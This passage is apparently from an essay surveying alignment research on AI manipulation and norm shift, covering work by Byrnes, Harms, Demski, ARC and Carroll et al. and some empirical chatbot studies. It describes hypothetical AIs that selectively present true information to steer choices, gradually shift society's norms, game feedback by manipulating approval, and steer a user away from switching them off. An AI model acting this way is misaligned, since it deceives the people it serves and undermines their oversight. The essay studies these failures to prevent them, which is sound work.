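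One critic replied that Armstrong had shown only that simple attempts fail, and that it would be very hard to prove that no specification exists. That is correct, but it doesn't give us a specification. He also doubted that better understanding rules out manipulation, and a version of his example shows why. A diner expects restaurant A to deserve 6 out of 10 and restaurant B to deserve 9, but they actually deserve 3 and 4. An AI shows her dozens of accurate reviews of B and none of A. She correctly lowers B to 4, so she goes to A, the worse restaurant. Her beliefs are more accurate overall, but her choice is worse than the one she would have made without the reviews. If the AI picked the reviews to send her to A, most of us would say it manipulated her.

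Armstrong saw some hope, because extreme manipulation differs clearly enough from explanation that we can forbid particular practices, and because an AI whose values are close to ours will have less reason to use them.

### Counsel, manipulation and free will

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, connects this older doubt to changing norms. He considers making a future AI that works somewhat like a human brain safe by giving it two kinds of motivation. One is a wish for people to feel more pleasure and less pain, which on its own might lead the AI to keep everyone on a heroin drip. The other, something like pride in respecting people's preferences and following their norms, is supposed to prevent that. Byrnes worries that the first would eventually outweigh the second. The AI, perhaps without ever intending to, would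 gradually shift people's norms until they accepted the drip, and it would not break any norms in the process.

He is unsure how serious this is, because the norm-following side of the AI might notice that its behavior was shifting people's judgment and take that as a reason to stop. He also declines to say whether the argument applies to today's language models.

Byrnes thinks that telling an AI not to manipulate people wouldn't stop it from shifting their norms, because our ordinary concept of manipulation is too confused. One reason he gives is that we tend to call an influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't. People who get good at changing what others want usually call it inspiration or leadership. An AI with the same habit could change people's norms a great deal and classify all of it as counsel.

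This is a fair description of how people excuse themselves. But "manipulation" must express more than disapproval, since we can say that a nurse was right to manipulate a patient. We also disapprove of a guest who argues against an afterlife at a funeral, but we don't call him manipulative. Byrnes, too, thinks the word describes something as well as expressing disapproval.

Byrnes argues that the ordinary idea of manipulation reflects a mistaken picture of free will. We imagine that a person's deepest wants have no causes outside her, so that she is the ultimate source of what she does. When Bob deceives someone about what a button does and she presses it, we attribute the press to Bob's will instead of hers. But everyone's wants have causes, such as genes, upbringing, hunger and conversation, and the better you can predict a person, the harder it is to see her as the ultimate source of anything.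 A very capable AI would predict people very well. Byrnes expects it to treat human wishes as one more thing that circumstances shape, so a rule against interfering with free choice would hardly constrain its plans.

Byrnes adds that the picture is partly Western. Joseph Henrich argues in *The WEIRDest People in the World* that people in many other societies think differently about free will and responsibility, and Byrnes admits that he struggles to understand these alternatives. If Byrnes is right, an AI that took its idea of manipulation from this picture would be applying one culture's idea to everyone. But he offers little evidence for this, and one reader who grew up in the West commented that he doesn't think of himself this way either.

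Many philosophers would also deny that the concept needs uncaused wants. They would say a wish is yours, whatever caused it, if it fits your other values and you would still have it after thinking about it. Byrnes himself mentions that people manage well with some false pictures. For example, someone can work at NASA even though the moon seems to follow them as they walk at night. But engineers who plan routes to the moon don't use that picture, and he expects that an AI that became good at modeling people would stop using our picture of people.

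### Definitions that leave norms out

Byrnes considers every more rigorous definition he can think of and finds none that solves his problem, though several would avoid relying on current norms.

Max Harms proposed, as a stopgap, comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalizing any difference. His formula multiplies the AI's score for giving someone more power by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the two sets of values are. This would catch the slow shift toward clingy companions, since it compares people with a world in which the AI didn't cause that shift. But Harms calls this penalty a bad choice, because it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy with someone who might learn from it.

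Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only basic values, not plans. On his view, the AI may tell you that the store is closed, which changes your plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much you care about pigs by telling you intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes conceded that he had perhaps overstated his objection. However, Harms's rule would exclude such stories even when they are true, and many people who came to care about animals this way would say that they learned something. An AI that has to leave your values as they would have been without it also can't protect you from someone else who is trying to change them.

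Another idea is that the AI should inform people but have no preference about what they end up wanting. (This is different from Klenk's indifference, which concerns whether an influence reveals reasons.) Byrnes thinks the idea matches our intuitions well, but he rejects it. He wants AI to explain difficult truths, especially about the dangers of AI, and he doubts anyone can do this without caring whether the listener understands. He would like an AI to resemble a disagreeable nerd who notices that you are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation.

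One commenter suggests that such an AI could try to help people understand the arguments fully while having no preference about what they conclude. This is probably the most useful amendment in the discussion, because good teachers do roughly this. But someone who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory also wants you to understand his evidence, and an AI with no preference about people's norms can still change them by accident.

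Another possible test is what a person would conclude for herself with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An influence would be counsel if it moved her toward those conclusions and manipulation if it moved her away. The stories about pigs would then be counsel if she would have come to care about pigs anyway. But Byrnes asks whether such reflection has a definite result, whether she might go mad in all that time, and whether we would like her conclusions. Somebody also has to decide which conditions are good. An AI that was confident about the result might override what she wants now, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

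Some researchers hope to define manipulation by boundaries instead. In statistics, a "Markov blanket" is a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings: once you know the state of the blanket, the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. A person's senses and actions might form such a blanket, and manipulation would be influence that bypasses it. This definition covers a chip implanted in someone's brain, but Iago's insinuations reach Othello through his ears, just as a friend's advice would. To classify them as manipulation, we would have to decide which of the things people hear are intrusions, and the definition was supposed to settle that.

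| Definition of manipulation | A fact changes someone's plan | True stories change what she cares about | Small steps change a whole society's norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making her values differ from what they would have been without the AI | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Aiming at what she ends up wanting | Only if the AI aims at it | Only if the AI aims at it | Only if the AI aims at it |
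| Moving her away from what she would conclude on reflection | Rarely | Depends on what she would conclude | Depends on what people would conclude |
| Getting past the boundary of her mind | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

### Describing deception, and asking to be warned

Several readers of Byrnes's post thought he gave up too much. One described deception without mentioning free will: A and H each have preferences, A tells H falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give H false beliefs, and H then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A's preferences. Byrnes answered that free will still affects how we think about such cases, even if a particular description leaves it out. That may be true of our intuitions, but the description works without them, and it would let us hold an AI to a rule that it can't change by changing people's norms. A false belief about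 a drug remains false however many people come to accept it. But an AI could still shift norms a long way by repetition and emphasis alone, which the rule doesn't cover.

Another commenter offered an indirect reason to think a general definition exists. A highly intelligent system probably solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones. If the part working on one of these could take over the others, the system would never finish anything complicated, so it must already have a way for its parts to cooperate without manipulating each other. Byrnes doubts that human minds have separate parts of this kind. He thinks we keep the larger goal in the back of our minds while we work on a detail. Even if the commenter is right, a rule that works among the parts of one system might not work between two people who want different things.

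A more practical reply is that people can set the standard themselves. A user could tell an AI not to do anything she would consider manipulative, and to warn her about borderline cases so that she can decide whether to allow them. If the AI is honest, it might say, "I like pink ponies a lot, so I'm going to keep emphasizing how wonderful they are." She can then tell it to stop.

The objection is that an AI that wants a world full of ponies would look for influence that works on her but that she doesn't regard as manipulation. From outside, we would expect it to find some, even though she would never notice anything wrong. It might also steer her away from the question that would make her switch it off. The defender answers that an AI that really wants to follow her instructions would have no reason to look for ways around them. This seems right, but it assumes that developers have already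 solved much of the problem. Her standards may also change, so that an influence she vetoes in January no longer bothers her in December, after a year of conversations with the same AI. As a precaution, someone else could keep her earlier answers and show them to her whenever she relaxes a standard.

### Which changes of mind are legitimate?

If she no longer objects in December, we need to know whether she has changed her mind for good reasons or the AI has worn her down. Abram Demski, in *Legitimate Deliberation*, starts from a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that you should trust your own future opinions. More exactly, Alice endorses Bob's opinion about some claim X if learning it would lead her to adopt it:

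P_Alice(X, given that P_Bob(X) = p) = p

Van Fraassen's principle puts Alice's future self in Bob's place. If she learns that she will be 80% confident of X tomorrow, after studying the evidence, she should be 80% confident now. But she shouldn't defer to her future self a year from now about what she had for lunch today, because she will have forgotten. Nor should she defer to herself when drunk or exhausted. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if we ought to trust it in this way. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he applies the idea to wants. Many people refuse to try heroin, although they know that they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in what they want as legitimate.

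The same idea applies to an AI that learns from human feedback. An AI that trusted all the feedback it would ever receive could manipulate people into approving of what it had done, then take their approval as proof that it had acted well. Demski wants it to trust only feedback that it expects to be legitimate. It would then learn nothing from approval it got by manipulating people, so it would gain nothing by manipulating them for it. This would deal with the clingy companions. If users approve only because the apps have worn down their objections, the AI should go by what the users would have said otherwise.

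This is a clear account of what goes wrong when an AI shifts norms, but we can't yet use it to decide which feedback to discount. Demski thinks legitimacy may be as complicated as human values. He lists dozens of features it might involve, from valid logic to fair trials, and one of his open questions is "What counts as manipulating a human?" He warns that an AI that recognized most kinds of manipulation but missed a few could still do catastrophic harm. He hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would work with people to improve it, so that errors shrink over time. One way to train such an AI would be to have a fast system predict what a slower, more trustworthy process of human deliberation would conclude.

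A commenter objects that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and that different starting ideas may lead to different results. For example, someone who defers to religious authority and someone who trusts only open debate may each regard the other's changes of mind as corrupt. Demski intends a single standard for everyone, so he must say that at least one of them is mistaken.

### Asking other possible future selves

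The Alignment Research Center has proposed a way to avoid deciding which influences are legitimate. An appendix to its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a hypothetical case in which you watch a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer whose only goal is more paperclips in the world. Five years later, you conclude that paperclips are wonderful and devote your life to making them. Looking back over those five years, you can't find anything wrong with how you reached that conclusion.

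But you could have seen any of many other advertisements instead, and beforehand you had no strong preference among them. In nearly all of the futures in which you saw a different one, you would think that spending your life making paperclips is a bad idea. If the AI goes by what your possible future selves think on the whole, it won't help you make paperclips. It doesn't need to know how the advertisement worked, or even that it was manipulative. The report relies on subtle manipulation being rare unless somebody carefully selects for it.

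A comment on Byrnes's post illustrates this with someone's concern for cats and dogs. In a simplified version, she starts at 0, and positive numbers mean caring more about cats. Three experiences will each move her up or down, the first by 1/2, the second by 1/4 and the third by 1/8. An AI that likes cats could bring her to +7/8 by choosing all three. But the eight possible combinations leave her anywhere from −7/8 to +7/8, with an average of 0. If the AI has to go by the average, it can't gain anything by choosing her experiences.

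The difficulty is that we have to judge how normal each future is, and people could disagree about that just as they disagree about manipulation. In the same example, suppose one powerful experience would move her toward cats by 1, and none would move her toward dogs. If we give equal weight to futures with and without that experience, the average is 0.5. If we consider the experience bizarre and give it a weight of one in ten, the average is 0.1.

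The report gives a counterexample in which people slowly go mad in most possible atmospheres and stay sane only in the one we have. Most of our possible future selves would then be mad, and the average would favor their opinions. The report suggests giving more weight to conditions that people have adapted to, which is sensible for air, but it is less clear which conditions count as normal for moral opinions. If a society gave up a cruel practice only because one unusual book happened to appear, and would have kept the practice in most other futures, averaging would treat that book the same way as the paperclip advertisement.

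Applied to norms, the proposal would have the AI predict whether people in futures where the apps had not become clingier would accept an hour of pleading. The report recommends separating the people who judge a future from those who live in it, because the AI then can't improve the verdict by making the inhabitants easy to please. However, the AI would have to predict opinions in worlds that never come about, and the report leaves open whether that is reasonable to ask.

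### Formal models of changeable preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies the problem mathematically. In the usual model, an AI takes actions that change the state of the world, receives a numerical reward after each one, and tries to maximize the total. The reward represents what people want, and the rules for calculating it are fixed. In the paper's model, those rules depend on a person's state of mind, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences, and the AI's actions can change that state. The AI's designers then have to decide which state of mind to use when scoring each action.

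In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob in his natural state rates being shown them at −100. Once he has seen them he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same thing at +100. If we suppose that doing nothing always scores 0, the totals over ten steps are these:

| Whose judgment counts | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
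| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 0 |
| Bob in his natural state | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 1,000 | 0 |

The first row adds one score of −100 to nine of +100. An AI that scores each step by Bob's opinion at that time will therefore displease him once to make him easier to please afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over a long period have roughly this incentive.

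Going by Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will feed him conspiracy theories forever, a problem called "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot built this way might keep encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought that a patient had when he signed up.

Bob's case matches the two options from the beginning of this section if he stands for a whole society and his state of mind stands for its norms. An AI that follows current norms has a reason to change them, and one that follows the norms of a fixed date will preserve their mistakes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts. Each either permits influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations.

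Carroll and colleagues also show that the mathematics alone can't settle the matter, because the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. Suppose a boy hates piano lessons but would be glad of them once he had learned to play. His parents' insistence on the lessons has the same structure as the case of Bob's conspiracy theories. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know something about pianos and conspiracy theories that isn't in the numbers. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

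Later work has reached much the same point. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preference an AI should follow if people's moral preferences change over time. It separates "legitimate" changes, such as when people work out what they think while making a series of decisions, from changes that we might want an AI to ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats people's changing preferences as something that an AI partly controls. It proposes limits on that control, including that the AI's influence should be bounded and that people should endorse the changes on reflection. The paper acknowledges that these limits are only one possible set, and that we can't define the right behavior without first deciding which changes count as improvements. It also argues that requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence,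 so a companion app that talks to someone every night would face stricter rules than a tool she uses once.

### Has AI already changed people's norms?

So far this worry is mostly theoretical, though there is good evidence that a chatbot can change one person's moral opinions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants judged short stories about moral violations and then talked with a chatbot. Without their knowledge, it tried to shift their judgments of half the stories and made neutral conversation for the other half, as a comparison. Their judgments shifted, and the shifts had grown two weeks later. But someone had instructed this chatbot to change people's minds, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when people who have changed their minds talk to each other.

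In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a chatbot without any such instruction. They had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. Repeated exposure affected how competent and useful participants found the model, and how close they felt to it, more than personalization did. Seeking advice from the model could also affect their stated willingness to seek advice from other people. These individual attitudes differ from norms, because someone can feel close to a chatbot and still think that people shouldn't confide in one.

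The study also can't show how people's attitudes would have developed without AI. It compared personalized models with one that wasn't personalized, so everyone in it used AI. Answering similar questions several times might have had some effect by itself. And if the conversations did change people's attitudes, the change may have been reasonable, since people who find something helpful have grounds to think better of it.

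No sound study yet seems to have measured a change in a whole population's norms and traced it to AI. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) examines how chatbots affect opinions in simulated groups, and leaves norms at the scale of nations to future research. Such research will be difficult. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) note that researchers increasingly study culture with the same kind of systems that are now changing it, and argue that this makes cultural change harder to predict even as measurements of culture become more precise.

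Harms's proposal has much the same difficulty. To find out how far AI has moved a society's norms, we would have to know where they would be without it. Researchers could survey the same people for years and compare those who use AI with those who don't. But people who avoid AI probably differ in other ways too, and they still live among neighbors, teachers and journalists who use it. The comparison will get harder as more people use AI, so researchers have reason to start recording now what people accept.
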